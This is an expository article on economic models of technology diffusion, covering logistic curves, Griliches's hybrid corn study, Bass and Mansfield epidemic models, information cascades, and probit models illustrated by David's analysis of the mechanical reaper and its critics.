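# How fast new technologies spread: epidemic, probit and evolutionary models of diffusion

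## What a diffusion curve measures, with hybrid corn as the example

The diffusion of technology is the spread of a new machine, material or method through the firms, farms or households that could use it. It usually takes years and often decades, even when the technology is clearly profitable, and economists and sociologists have long tried to explain the delay. Hybrid seed corn, the standard example, is considered to have spread quickly. According to official figures given in Sutch (2011), *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, hybrids covered about 0.1 percent of U.S. corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3 percent in 1960.

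A few terms have fixed meanings in the diffusion literature. *Adoption* is a firm's or person's first use of a technology, and *diffusion* is its spread through a population. The *ceiling* is the share of the population at which diffusion levels off, and it may lie below 100 percent because some firms or people may never gain from adopting. A *process innovation* is a new way of producing something, as opposed to a new product for sale. Hybrid seed is a process innovation for the farmer, who sells the same corn but gets more of it per acre. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a firm that has not yet adopted will do so. If 200 farmers have not adopted by January and 50 of them do so during the year, the hazard rate is about 25 percent a year.

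The vertical axis of a diffusion curve can show the share of firms that use the technique at all, or the share of output (here, acreage) that comes from it. The choice matters a good deal. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reproduced Iowa survey data in which almost no farmers planted their whole corn crop with hybrids on the first try. If a hundred farms of equal size each try the new seed on a tenth of their land, adoption is 100 percent by the first measure and 10 percent by the second.

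### The logistic curve

Against time, the share of users tends to trace an S: slow, then fast, then slow again. The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve,

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt))),

where P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the slope and a fixes the curve's position on the calendar. Differentiating gives

dP/dt = bP(K − P)/K.

Growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the share still to be reached. Growth peaks when P is half the ceiling K, at bK/4 a year. Dividing growth by K − P, the share that will switch but has not yet done so, gives the hazard rate, bP/K. The hazard rate starts near zero and climbs towards b. If it were constant, the curve would be steepest at the start and flatten from then on, instead of forming an S. So something raises the hazard rate as diffusion proceeds, and the rival theories differ mainly over what it is.

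Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds form,

ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt,

which is a straight line in time, so that anyone with a ruler or a least-squares program can estimate a and b once K is known. It also turns the slope into years. At 10 percent of the ceiling the log-odds are ln(1/9), and at 90 percent they are ln 9. The difference is ln 81, about 4.39, and the line climbs b units a year, so the *10–90 time* is ln(81)/b, or roughly 4.4/b. A slope of 1.02, which is the figure for Iowa, means 4.3 years. Half that slope means twice the time.

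### What Griliches did with the corn data

Corn normally pollinates in the open, with wind carrying pollen from plant to plant, and the farmer saves good ears for next year's seed. To make hybrid seed, a breeder first pollinates plants with their own pollen for four or more years, which yields uniform but feeble inbred lines, and then crosses two unrelated lines. The cross restores the vigor, and some crosses do markedly better than the original corn. But the inbred parents bore so little seed that hybrid seed was prohibitively expensive. In 1918, Donald F. Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station suggested crossing two hybrids, and this "double cross" made commercial seed possible. Seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less, so the farmer has to buy fresh seed every year.

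A hybrid that thrives in Iowa may fail in Alabama, so breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each region. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral thesis at Chicago, described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. He therefore separated two delays that a national total combines: the wait until good seed was on sale in a district and the time farmers there took to accept it.

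His data were the percentages of corn acreage in hybrids, year by year, for 31 states and for 132 of the smaller crop reporting districts inside them. He fitted a logistic to each and so boiled every series down to three numbers: the *origin*, which he defined as the date at which the area reached 10 percent of its ceiling, the slope and the ceiling. Some of the state estimates, with the slopes converted into years:

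| State | Origin | Slope b | 10–90 time (years) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

The curves fit very closely, with an r² (the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for) of 0.89 to 0.99 across the states. Griliches advised caution about these figures. He had chosen each ceiling by eye, trying values on logistic graph paper until the points fell on a straight line, and had dropped observations below 5 and above 95 percent of the ceiling. The official statistics came from a mail survey that about 70 percent of recipients didn't answer, and the state statisticians who adjusted the returns were told, in essence,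 "When in doubt, use a growth curve". After reading their correspondence, he thought this had done little harm. He used the logistic to summarize the data, not as a law of nature, and noted that the cumulative normal curve would have worked almost as well.

The ceilings are the least reliable of the three numbers. By 1960 Griliches saw adoption in the South still rising, towards roughly 70 to 80 percent, well above the 53 percent he had fitted for Louisiana. Setting a ceiling too low also makes the estimated slope too steep, because the area seems to approach its limit sooner. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, used later data and alternative measures of speed to reassess how much of the difference between states is explained by profitability.

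Georgia reached its 10 percent mark twelve years after Iowa because farmers in the Southeast could buy hardly any good hybrid seed until the middle 1940s. Griliches argued that seed companies went first where they expected to make the most money. He measured an area's attractiveness by its market density, which is corn acreage (adjusted for the ceiling) divided by all land in farms. Across states, the correlation between density and the date of origin is a modest −0.44. When he grouped districts by the year in which they reached 10 percent, it strengthened to −0.82, and to −0.94 without the Southeast, where the experiment stations were late and some states obstructed outside seed firms. Grouping averages out a lot of noise, so it should strengthen the correlation somewhat by itself.

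The map could also be explained by hybrids simply spreading outward from where they began, since the density of corn falls with distance from the Corn Belt. Griliches admitted that he could hardly separate the two explanations in the ungrouped data. But simple spread is harder to square with the fact that hybrid corn was invented in the East and took off commercially in the heart of the Corn Belt, where the customers were. Similarly, in southeastern Pennsylvania, a district with denser corn than its neighbors got hybrids before they did. Seed company executives also told Griliches that they had chosen where to go based on the size of the market.

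Griliches tried to explain slopes and ceilings by the farmer's profit from hybrid seed. Breeders commonly estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent whatever the soil, so a farm that used to get 50 bushels an acre stood to gain more bushels than one that got 20, and a farm with more acres of corn gained more in total. Those two variables, the old yield and corn acres per farm, accounted for 67 percent of the variation in slopes across states and 69 percent across districts (in logarithms, after an adjustment for differing ceilings). For ceilings, they accounted for 71 percent across states but only 39 percent across districts, even with capital per farm added. Griliches expected slopes to follow profit partly because it takes fewer seasons to notice a large difference between two kinds of seed than a small one.

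The old yield, however, is a stand-in for how far hybrids outyielded ordinary corn. He needed one because his three sets of figures on that difference showed no relationship when he spot-checked them against each other, a result he called very discouraging. His regressions were broadly similar when he substituted farmers' own reports of the difference, which gives the stand-in some support.

### The farmers and the sociologists

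Sociologists had already studied hybrid corn, but they asked which farmers adopt first and which adopt last. In 1942, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the state's experiment station funded a study by Bryce Ryan, who sent his assistant Neal Gross to interview 300 farmers around two Iowa towns, Scranton and Grand Junction. The farmers recalled when they had heard of the seed, from whom, and when they first planted it. Their adoption dates formed a bell-shaped distribution, so the cumulative number of adopters followed an S-shaped curve. Salesmen were usually the first to tell them about hybrids, but it was mainly neighbors who persuaded them to try the seed. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross stressed both how complete the change was and how uneven, with some farmers using the seed ten years or more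 before others.

*How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a 1955 bulletin from Iowa State College, put the average time from first hearing of hybrid seed to adopting it at seven years. Yet Iowa went from 10 to 90 percent adoption in 4.3 years. The two figures are compatible because the curve's slope measures how widely adoption dates are scattered, which need not depend on how long each farmer waited. If every farmer in Iowa had heard of the seed in the same spring and waited exactly seven years, the curve would have been a vertical step.

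Griliches provoked sociologists by arguing in his 1957 study that personality, education and social standing might determine which individual adopts first, but that over the long run and across regions such variables "tend to cancel themselves out", leaving economic variables as the main determinants. He had tried a level-of-living index in the state regressions and found no significant effect. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) describes the dispute that followed. Critics writing in *Rural Sociology* answered that adoption depends mainly on whether a new practice is compatible with what farmers already do and believe, and on who talks to whom. Griliches called this a "false dichotomy", because compatibility and access to persuasive information affect how profitable the seed is, or looks, and so are not alternatives to profitability as an explanation.

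The reply is clever, but it weakens the argument, because if profitability covers everything that makes a farmer more or less willing to switch, no observation could count against it. The narrower claim in the regressions, about yields and acres, can be tested, but Griliches conceded a real difficulty with it. Poor corn and poor people go together in the United States, so either could explain slow acceptance in a poor corn area. His best counterexample to the poverty explanation was the western edge of the Corn Belt, in the Dakotas, Nebraska and Kansas, where the corn land was bad and farmers were slow to switch without being especially poor.

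Hybrids performed best only with fertilizer, more water and weed control, which required tanks, perhaps a new well, and credit to survive a failed harvest. Farms differed in all of these. David also concludes that a well-informed farmer could weigh the costs and returns and reasonably decide against hybrids, and that more information would not change that decision.

### How good was the early seed?

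Griliches assumed that hybrids were clearly better from the moment they went on sale, so only ignorance and uncertainty held farmers back. Sutch examined the Iowa corn yield tests, in which volunteer farmers grew hybrid and ordinary corn in adjacent fields, and found a smaller advantage. From 1926 to 1933 the hybrids' advantage averaged 9.3 percent, and in the district where adoption first took off it was 7 percent. At the average Iowa yield of 38.2 bushels an acre, a 9.3 percent advantage adds less than four bushels. Good farmers, with yields of 61.3 bushels, might gain almost six.

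But hybrid seed cost $6.00 a bushel, or $2.00 an acre, since a bushel planted three acres. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed just over six extra bushels an acre to break even. By this calculation the early adopters lost money, and Sutch attributes their enthusiasm to salesmanship. Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and promoted hybrids through the department's publications. The company's salesmen offered reluctant farmers free seed for half their land in return for half the extra crop.

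The break-even figure is sensitive to its assumptions. In an earlier version, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption*, Sutch (2008) put it at nine bushels because he assumed that a bushel of seed planted only two acres. The figure also depends on using the lowest corn prices of the Depression. At 50 cents a bushel it drops to four bushels, which a good farmer could reach and an average one nearly could. Griliches estimated a return of 300 to 1,000 percent on the extra cost of seed in Kansas, but his data begin in 1940, so he and Sutch could both be right about the years they studied.

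Droughts in 1934 and 1936 left 30 to 40 percent of Iowa's corn acreage not worth harvesting. Hybrids withstood drought far better than ordinary corn; one seed company president recalled that in many parts of Iowa they yielded about twice as much in 1936. In 1937 the hybrid share jumped by 21.2 percentage points in Iowa, 22.3 in Illinois and 17.4 in Indiana. Griliches's fitted curves imply gains of about 17, 12 and 6 points for that year, so adoption rose faster than a smooth logistic predicts. It is less certain that the drought was the cause. Indiana was mostly outside the drought area, and Sutch grants that one can hardly separate the drought's effect from that of the department's 1936 yearbook, which advertised hybrid gains of up to 35 percent.

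According to Sutch, the new sales then paid for research that produced better seed. Hybrid corn's median yield advantage in the Iowa tests rose from 9 percent before the droughts to 14 percent in 1937–39. Sutch suggests that hybrid corn might have failed without the droughts and Wallace's campaign. William L. Brown, who wrote a history of corn with Wallace, thought the seed was so superior that even the most conservative farmers would eventually have adopted it, and that Wallace's editorials only sped this up. The yield tests support Sutch on the size of the early advantage, but they cannot show what would have happened without the drought. They also weaken the assumption that farmers were slowly discovering a fixed advantage, because the advantage grew while farmers were deciding.

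### Why pooled regions look slow

The speed measured from a diffusion curve also depends on which population the curve covers. Suppose two regions of equal size each have a slope of 1, and so take 4.4 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, but the second starts six years after the first. Their combined share takes 8.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Someone fitting a single logistic to the total would get a slope of about one half and might conclude that the technology was much less attractive than it was, although adoption within each region was no slower.

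Griliches's tables show the same effect on a smaller scale. Illinois as a state has a slope of 0.79, but seven of the nine Illinois districts he fitted have steeper slopes, the highest being 1.18 (a 10–90 time of 3.7 years). The districts reached their 10 percent marks at different dates between 1935 and 1939, so combining them makes the rise more gradual. The national curve is flattened much more, because it includes the years when southern farmers had no suitable hybrid to plant. David points out that this is a problem for anyone who reads the slope as a measure of profitability, since differences in start dates alone lower the pooled slope. It is also unclear how finely to divide the data, because states and counties are both arbitrary units for this purpose.

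### One curve, several explanations

An S-shaped curve can arise in several ways. Non-users may learn about a technique from users, so word spreads faster as the number of users grows. Edwin Mansfield used this explanation to justify the logistic curve in his 1960s studies of industrial machinery. Alternatively, all firms may already know about the technique and adopt it one after another as falling costs and better versions make it profitable in more circumstances. In a third account, firms that use the technique earn more, expand faster and take over a growing share of output, even if no other firm changes its methods. Firms may also deliberately wait to see what rivals do or what the next model offers, or they may delay because their old equipment still works or because the new technique is of little use until they reorganize work around it.

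David shows that several of these explanations lead to the same logistic equation, where b represents the rate of persuasion in one and the cost advantage of the new method in another. An r² of 0.99 is therefore not evidence for one of them over the others. Choosing between them requires data on who adopted when, what they knew at the time and what the technology was worth to them.

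## Epidemic models, in which adoption spreads from users to non-users

An epidemic model treats a new technology like an infection that firms using it pass on to firms that don't. According to the survey *Models of Technology Diffusion*, the premise is that firms are slow to use a new technology because they lack information, such as what it does and how to use it. The hazard rate rises as diffusion proceeds because non-users have more users to learn from.

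### The logistic curve from chance meetings

Suppose that each firm without the technique meets c other firms a year, at random, from anywhere in the industry. If a share P of the industry already uses the technique, cP of those meetings are with users. Suppose also that each meeting with a user has a small probability m of persuading the non-user. The hazard rate is then cmP. Writing b for cm, and remembering that non-users make up a share 1 − P of the industry, we get

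dP/dt = bP(1 − P),

which is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100 percent. With six meetings a year and a one in ten chance of persuasion at each, b is 0.6 and the 10–90 time is 7.3 years.

The factor P depends on what David calls complete and random mixing, in which a firm is as likely to meet a user at the other end of the country as one next door. The factor 1 − P implies that all the remaining firms are equally open to persuasion, that the size of the industry is fixed, and that no firm gives up the technique after adopting it. A constant b means that firms meet as often, and users are as persuasive, in the tenth year as in the first, even if the technique has become cheaper or better.

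The equation also requires at least one initial user, because growth is zero when P is zero. With one user among 1,000 firms and b at 0.6, the technique takes 7.8 years to reach 10 percent of the industry, longer than it then takes to go from 10 to 90 percent. The model therefore accounts for a long period of low adoption after the first use, but it does not explain why the first user adopted.

### Adding an outside source: the Bass model

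Firms also hear about new techniques from salesmen, advertisements, trade journals and government advisers, none of whom need be users. If these outside sources persuade a constant fraction p of the non-users each year, and users persuade nobody, then dP/dt = p(1 − P). The solution is P = 1 − exp(−pt), which is steepest at the start and has no S. Combining the two channels gives

dP/dt = (p + qP)(1 − P).

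This is the Bass model, which Frank Bass proposed for sales of consumer durables. It reduces to the logistic when p is zero. According to *Social heterogeneities in classical new product diffusion*, the model combines innovation and imitation, which Fourt and Woodlock (1960) and Mansfield (1961) had already described.

Starting from no users at all, the solution is

P(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)exp(−(p + q)t)).

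The rate of adoption, (p + qP)(1 − P), peaks where its derivative with respect to P is zero, at P = (q − p)/(2q). Adoption reaches this level at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, adoption starts at 3 percent of the population per year. It peaks after ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46 percent have adopted and the rate is 11 percent per year. The 10–90 time is 9.5 years. The share of the population persuaded by outside sources is the sum of p(1 − P) over the whole process, which equals (p/q)ln(1 + q/p), or 0.21. Outside sources therefore persuade about a fifth of the population, and users persuade the rest. Three quarters of that fifth adopt before the peak, when there are fewer users to learn from.

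Adoption is always fastest before the halfway point if there is any outside source, and the curve is not S-shaped if p is as large as q. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, cites the economist Paul Geroski's observation that many real curves are also steepest before diffusion has reached half its ceiling. This lopsidedness does not prove that there is an outside source. The economist Stephen Davies showed that contact alone produces it if the population consists of two groups, one easier to persuade than the other. The easier group adopts first, and the reluctant group lengthens the end of the curve.

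To fit his model, Bass regressed each period's sales on the number of adopters so far and on the square of that number. The regression's three coefficients yield p, q and the eventual number of adopters, or ceiling, which Griliches had chosen by eye for hybrid corn. Bass found that the model generally forecast the size and timing of peak sales well for eleven consumer durables. But the squared term, which determines the ceiling, matters little until growth starts to slow, so a forecaster with only early data still largely has to guess the ceiling.

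### Mansfield's twelve innovations

The standard application to industry is Mansfield's *Technical change and the rate of imitation* (1961). Mansfield studied how quickly other firms adopt a new technique after one firm introduces it. He traced twelve innovations through the major firms of four American industries: bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. Most were new plant or equipment, such as the continuous mining machine, the by-product coke oven and the diesel locomotive. He counted a firm as an adopter as soon as it began using the technique, however little of its output depended on it.

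Diffusion was slow. According to Metcalfe's summary, half the firms in an industry took five to ten years on average to begin using an important innovation, and in many cases longer. Looking back in the mid-1980s, Mansfield wrote in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to begin. Firms imitated the innovator very quickly in some cases and took decades in others.

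Mansfield's explanation has two stages. In the first, he took the firms that had not adopted by the beginning of a period and asked what fraction of them would adopt during it, which is the hazard rate. He supposed that this fraction depends on the share of firms already using the technique, on how profitable the technique is and on how large an investment it requires, without specifying the form of the relationship. He then approximated the unknown function by a Taylor series, which replaces a smooth function with a constant, plus terms in each variable, plus terms in their squares and products, and so on. He dropped everything of third order and higher, and also the square of the share of users. That leaves a hazard rate of

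β + bP, with b = a₀ + a₁(profitability) + a₂(size of investment).

Multiplying by 1 − P gives the equation that Bass later used, with β as the outside source. But Mansfield also required the share of users to shrink to zero as one goes back indefinitely in time, which forces β to be zero and leaves the logistic. He fitted its log-odds line to each innovation, which gave twelve slopes. The fits were good, with a correlation between log-odds and time above 0.89 in every case, although he had only about ten observations per innovation.

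In the second stage he tried to explain why the slopes differ. He measured profitability by comparing payout periods, meaning the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. His index R is the payout period that firms required of their investments, divided by the average payout period of the innovation, so an R of 2 means that the innovation pays for itself twice as fast as it has to. He measured the size of the investment, s, as a percentage of the firms' average total assets. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, restated the result in terms of the 10–90 time, g, in years:

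1/g = k + 0.121R − 0.006s,

where the constant k is −0.066 for brewing, −0.118 for iron and steel, −0.130 for coal and −0.134 for railroads.

In this equation, small differences in profitability greatly change how fast an innovation spreads. For a railroad innovation that costs half a percent of a firm's assets, an R of 1.5 implies a 10–90 time of about 22 years, and an R of 2 implies less than 10. Speed also depends on the industry, and at an R of 1.5 the same innovation would have a 10–90 time 14 years shorter in brewing than on the railroads. Mansfield suggested that the railroads might be slow because of conservative managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway labor, but noted that their differences from coal and steel could be due to chance.

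The correlation between the fitted and actual speeds was 0.997, and Metcalfe says that profitability and capital cost explain nine tenths of the variation. But Mansfield estimated six numbers (four industry constants and two coefficients) from only twelve data points, which made a close fit easier to get and makes the correlation less impressive. The effect of profitability is large, but the coefficient on the size of the investment is slightly less than twice its standard error. He also tested the durability of the old equipment, the growth of the industry, the business cycle and a time trend. All of them had effects in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant, which with so few innovations is weak evidence that they don't matter. Bela Gold and colleagues studied thirteen innovations in the United States and found so many special circumstances that they doubted whether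 any universal model of this kind could work.

The second stage also does not test whether firms learn from each other. Mansfield showed that more profitable techniques spread faster, but nearly every theory of diffusion would predict that.

### What the derivation leaves out

Mansfield's derivation of the logistic curve from a general theory of investment depends on dropping the squared term and setting β to zero. If he had not done both, he would have had a different curve. Davies called the model an ingenious application of the epidemic model and argued that Mansfield could have assumed the logistic equation at the start without losing any economic content.

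Setting β to zero also means that profitability affects the hazard rate only through b, which the model multiplies by the share of users. This has the odd implication that when there are no users, nobody will adopt a machine, even one that would earn back its cost in a month.

The model also doesn't predict which firms adopt first. It gives every non-user the same hazard rate, so the order in which firms adopt is a matter of chance. Yet Mansfield's study of individual firms, covering fourteen innovations, found that large firms and firms that stood to earn more from an innovation tended to adopt it sooner. The model leaves out both influences. But he found only a weak tendency for the same firms to be early every time, and no consistent relationship between early adoption and a firm's growth, profits, liquidity or the age of its managers. Chance, or factors that an outside observer can't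 distinguish from chance, may therefore play a considerable part.

The S-shaped curve requires early users to be scattered among non-users, as they are when contact is random. If a thousand farms lie along a road, each farmer talks only to the two next door, and the first adopter is in the middle, then only the farmers at the two edges of the adopting stretch have a neighbor left to persuade. The number of new adopters per year is therefore the same whether ten farms have adopted or five hundred, and total adoption rises in a straight line until every farm has adopted. Early users may be far from scattered in industries where firms mostly talk to their neighbors or to firms much like themselves.

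David's main objection is that firms in the model don't make a decision, because information reaches them by accident and they act on it. A real firm that suspects it is missing a large profit can send an engineer to look at a rival's plant, and the makers of the machine have a strong reason to advertise it. David points out that Mansfield's mechanism leaves out the costs and benefits of searching for information, as well as the money that seed companies and government agencies spend on spreading it. Mansfield's equation allows for some of this because b rises with profitability. But b then depends on firms' choices about what to find out as well as on how often they happen to meet, and the model doesn't explain those choices.

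### Knowing that a technique exists and knowing that it works

Defenders of the epidemic model use "information" to mean practical knowledge of how a technique performs, not just news that it exists. Before spending money on it, a manager needs to know how well it works in a similar plant, with similar materials and workers, how often it breaks down, and how long the staff take to learn it. Nobody knows these things until firms have run the technique for a while, and much of this knowledge is easier to show to a visitor than to write down. If "information" meant only news that a technique exists, the model would be implausible for most industrial technologies. For example, the trade press could describe continuous annealing to the whole steel industry in one issue, so it is hard to believe that the managers of a large steel company needed ten years to hear about it.

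Research on farmers supports the distinction. In Mansfield's summary, mass media are the most important source when a farmer first becomes aware of an innovation, but friends and neighbors are the most important when the farmer is ready to try it. Farmers heard about hybrid corn from salesmen, for example, but neighbors did most of the persuading. Mansfield also describes a "two-step flow of communication", in which early users rely on sources outside their own circle and then serve as models for less expert peers. This resembles the Bass model, except that different people respond to the two channels.

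This defense makes a slow, user-to-user channel believable, but it doesn't show that the channel sets the pace of diffusion. If many farmers were like David's, who know all about hybrid seed and rightly decline it, adoption would depend on a change in costs or prices, even if word of the technique spread just as the model describes.

### Information cascades

Firms can sometimes see what others have chosen but not how it turned out. If they treat those choices as evidence, this can lead to an *information cascade*, in which everyone copies the others regardless of their own information.

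Suppose a technique is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Firms decide one after another, and each has a private report from its engineers that is right two times out of three. The first firm follows its report, so the second can infer that report from the first firm's choice. If the second firm's report agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two reports conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume the second firm follows its own. Suppose both adopt. The third firm then knows of two favorable reports, so it adopts even if its own is unfavorable. Later firms therefore can't infer its report from its choice. The fourth firm and every firm after it are in the same position as the third, so the whole industry adopts on the basis of two reports.

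If the first two firms disagree, their reports cancel out and the third firm decides as if it were the first. A cascade begins when a pair of firms agrees. The chance that both reports are right is 4/9, against 1/9 that both are wrong, so one cascade in five leads firms to the wrong choice. A useless technique may spread through an industry, or every firm may turn down a good one because the first two did. In the epidemic model, by contrast, a firm that hasn't adopted has no influence on anyone.

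Because a cascade rests on so little information, a few firms publishing their actual results could overturn it. Cascades are therefore more plausible for techniques whose results stay inside the firm, such as a new way of organizing management, than for a crop that neighbors can see from the road. Once copying has begun, a firm learns nothing more by watching others choose, so it has no reason to wait for more of them to do so. A cascade could therefore explain why firms adopt in a rush, but a long slow start would need another cause, such as a reluctance to be one of the first two.

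## Probit models, in which each firm adopts when adoption pays for it

In a probit model, firms may all know about a technology, but adopting it pays for some of them before others. *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls this the leading alternative to the epidemic model. Firms differ in size, wages and other ways, so a machine that saves money in one firm can lose money in another. As the machine gets cheaper or labor gets more expensive, adoption becomes profitable for more firms. The name comes from a statistical method that biologists devised for poison trials, in which an insect dies once the dose exceeds its tolerance.

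### From a falling break-even point to a logistic curve

Let z be the characteristic that decides whether adoption pays, such as a farm's acres of grain, and let F(z) be the share of firms with a value of z or less. At time t, adoption pays for every firm above the break-even point z*(t). The share of users, D, is therefore

D(t) = 1 − F(z*(t)).

If firms stay the same size, D rises only when the break-even size z* falls. Typically there are a few very large firms, many mid-sized ones and a few very small ones. As z* falls, it passes through them in that order, which produces the S-shape. If z* stops falling, diffusion stops too, and the ceiling is the share of firms above the lowest value z* reached.

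David gives a case in which the curve is exactly logistic. Suppose z has a log-logistic distribution, which means that the share of firms above any value z is

1 − F(z) = 1/(1 + (z/m)^γ),

where m is the median and γ is the shape. A larger γ means that firms are more alike. Suppose also that the break-even point falls at a constant proportional rate λ, so that z*(t) = z*(0)exp(−λt). Putting z*(t) into the distribution gives the odds of adoption, D/(1 − D) = (m/z*(t))^γ. Taking logs,

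ln(D/(1 − D)) = γ ln(m/z*(0)) + γλt.

This is the log-odds line of a logistic curve with slope γλ.

With γ = 2 and λ = 0.1, the slope is 0.2 and the 10–90 time is about 22 years. Counting farms gives the same answer. If the median farm has 30 acres of grain and γ is 2, a tenth of farms have more than 90 acres and nine tenths have more than 10. The break-even point has to fall from 90 acres to 10, which takes ln(9)/0.1, or 22 years, at 10 percent a year. If farms were more alike, with γ = 4, the break-even point would only have to fall from 52 acres to 17, which takes 11 years.

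The hazard rate in this model is γλD. It rises in proportion to the share of users, as in the epidemic model, even though firms don't learn from one another.

### Why a steep curve need not mean a profitable innovation

Neither γ nor λ measures how profitable the innovation is. Suppose that a second machine has half the break-even acreage of the first at every date, so that it is a much better buy on any given farm. Its greater profitability shifts the diffusion curve earlier by ln(2)/0.1, or about seven years, without making it steeper. David concludes that the slope "says nothing at all about the relative profitability of the innovation", which contradicts how Griliches and Mansfield interpreted the slope.

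Both did find steeper slopes where profits were higher. David suspects that Mansfield's result came from the innovations with heavy fixed costs, and that the latter's measures partly reflected the scale on which firms expected to produce. Profit could also affect the slope indirectly, for instance if a lucrative machine attracts more manufacturers and its price falls faster, but this effect would work through λ.

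The slope also depends on how fast the firms grow. If every firm grows at a rate μ, the break-even point falls relative to the median at a rate of λ + μ, and the slope becomes γ(λ + μ). Growth of 2 percent a year would cut the 22 years in the example to about 18.

### The mechanical reaper

David developed the approach in a 1966 study of the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting wheat and other small grains. It replaced the cradle, a scythe with a frame that catches the stalks. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick in 1834, but according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation was the high price of wheat during the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain. David argued instead that most farms had been too small.

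A reaper cost the same however many acres it cut, but the wages it saved rose with each acre. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's formula for the acreage at which a reaper breaks even. The yearly cost of a reaper is (d + r/2)C, where C is its price, d the rate of depreciation and r the rate of interest. The interest rate is halved because the machine is worth, on average, about half its price over its life. Dividing the yearly cost by the wages saved per acre gives the break-even acreage.

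David assumed that a reaper lasted ten years, that the interest rate was 6 percent and that the machine saved about 0.27 of a day's labor per acre. At the prices of 1849–53, a reaper cost as much as 97.6 days of farm labor, or 12.7 days' wages a year, and a farm needed 46.5 acres of small grains to break even. By the mid-1850s wages had risen relative to the price of the machine. A reaper then cost 73.8 days' labor, and the break-even point had fallen to 35.1 acres. The average farm had grown from about 25 acres of small grains to about 30. The gap between the average farm and the break-even point therefore shrank from about 21 acres to 5, and roughly two thirds of the change came from the lower break-even point. For this reason, David gave more weight to wages and machine prices than to the growth of farms. He also thought that the reaper had needed the improvements that McCormick patented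 in 1845.

But even in the mid-1850s, the average farm was below the break-even point. Comparing the two averages shows that conditions were becoming more favorable to the reaper, but not how many farmers should have bought one, which depends on the whole distribution of farm sizes. Pomfret supplied that distribution for Ontario, where reapers spread about ten years later than in the United States. He estimated that the break-even point there fell from nearly 250 acres of total farmland in 1860 to 122 acres in 1870. These figures include woods and pasture, so they aren't comparable with David's. Pomfret's predicted numbers of reapers followed the actual numbers and formed an S-shaped curve.

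Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, reached a different conclusion about causes. He reports that better reaper design mattered most in Ontario, followed by the larger scale of farming, with wages and machine prices last. He attributed the disagreement to David's use of averages. The effect of a change in the break-even point depends on how many farms lie between the old and new values. In the example with a median of 30 acres and γ = 2, lowering it from 100 acres to 90 raises adoption from 8 percent to 10, while lowering it from 35 acres to 25 raises adoption from 42 percent to 59.

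### Farmers who shared and hired

David's calculation treats each farm as a separate buyer. But two neighbors with 25 acres each could buy one reaper together for their 50 acres, which is above the break-even point even at the prices of 1849–53. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, sampled the McCormick company's sales ledgers and found that joint buyers bought 24 percent of the reapers in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859.

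Owners also cut their neighbors' grain for pay. An 1849 McCormick advertisement described farmers who had earned back the machine's price this way in one harvest, and in an 1861 circular for a rival make, a customer reported using his machine on about fifteen other farms. Manufacturers had an obvious reason to print such stories, but Olmstead also cites farmers' diaries. Owners had a clear incentive to take on this work. By Pomfret's estimate, a reaper could cut around 110 acres in a season, so a farmer with 30 acres used little more than a quarter of its capacity.

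If farmers everywhere could easily hire the machine, farm size would not affect adoption in the model. A farmer with ten acres and a farmer with a hundred would both compare the hire charge per acre with the wages saved per acre, and they would reach the same answer.

Olmstead also questioned the cost figures. An Illinois agricultural committee of the 1850s assumed that a machine would last five years, and one manufacturer's credit terms in 1860 implied an interest rate of 29 percent. Changing only the machine's life, from ten years to five, raises David's break-even point for the mid-1850s from 35 acres to 62, about twice the acreage of the average farm. With a break-even point that high, the surge in sales is hard to explain unless many buyers expected to use the machine on their neighbors' grain as well as their own.

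David answers that the machine was indivisible and difficult to rent out commercially at the time. Pomfret gives some reasons why renting might have been difficult. Grain had to be cut within about ten days, and whoever had the reaper second risked an overripe crop that was shedding its seed. Early reapers weighed more than half a ton and were awkward to move between farms. Pomfret found no record of sharing in Ontario, though he considered the case against it far from proven.

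Evidence from the United States contradicts David on this point. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, used much more data on early buyers. They found that a surprisingly large number were small farmers, and that local markets and exchanges between neighbors had helped the reaper spread quickly. Sharing was difficult, but many farmers evidently managed it. A break-even point may still have existed for a group of neighbors. If so, the relevant z is the acreage within reach of one machine, and a count of reaper owners understates how many farms used reapers.

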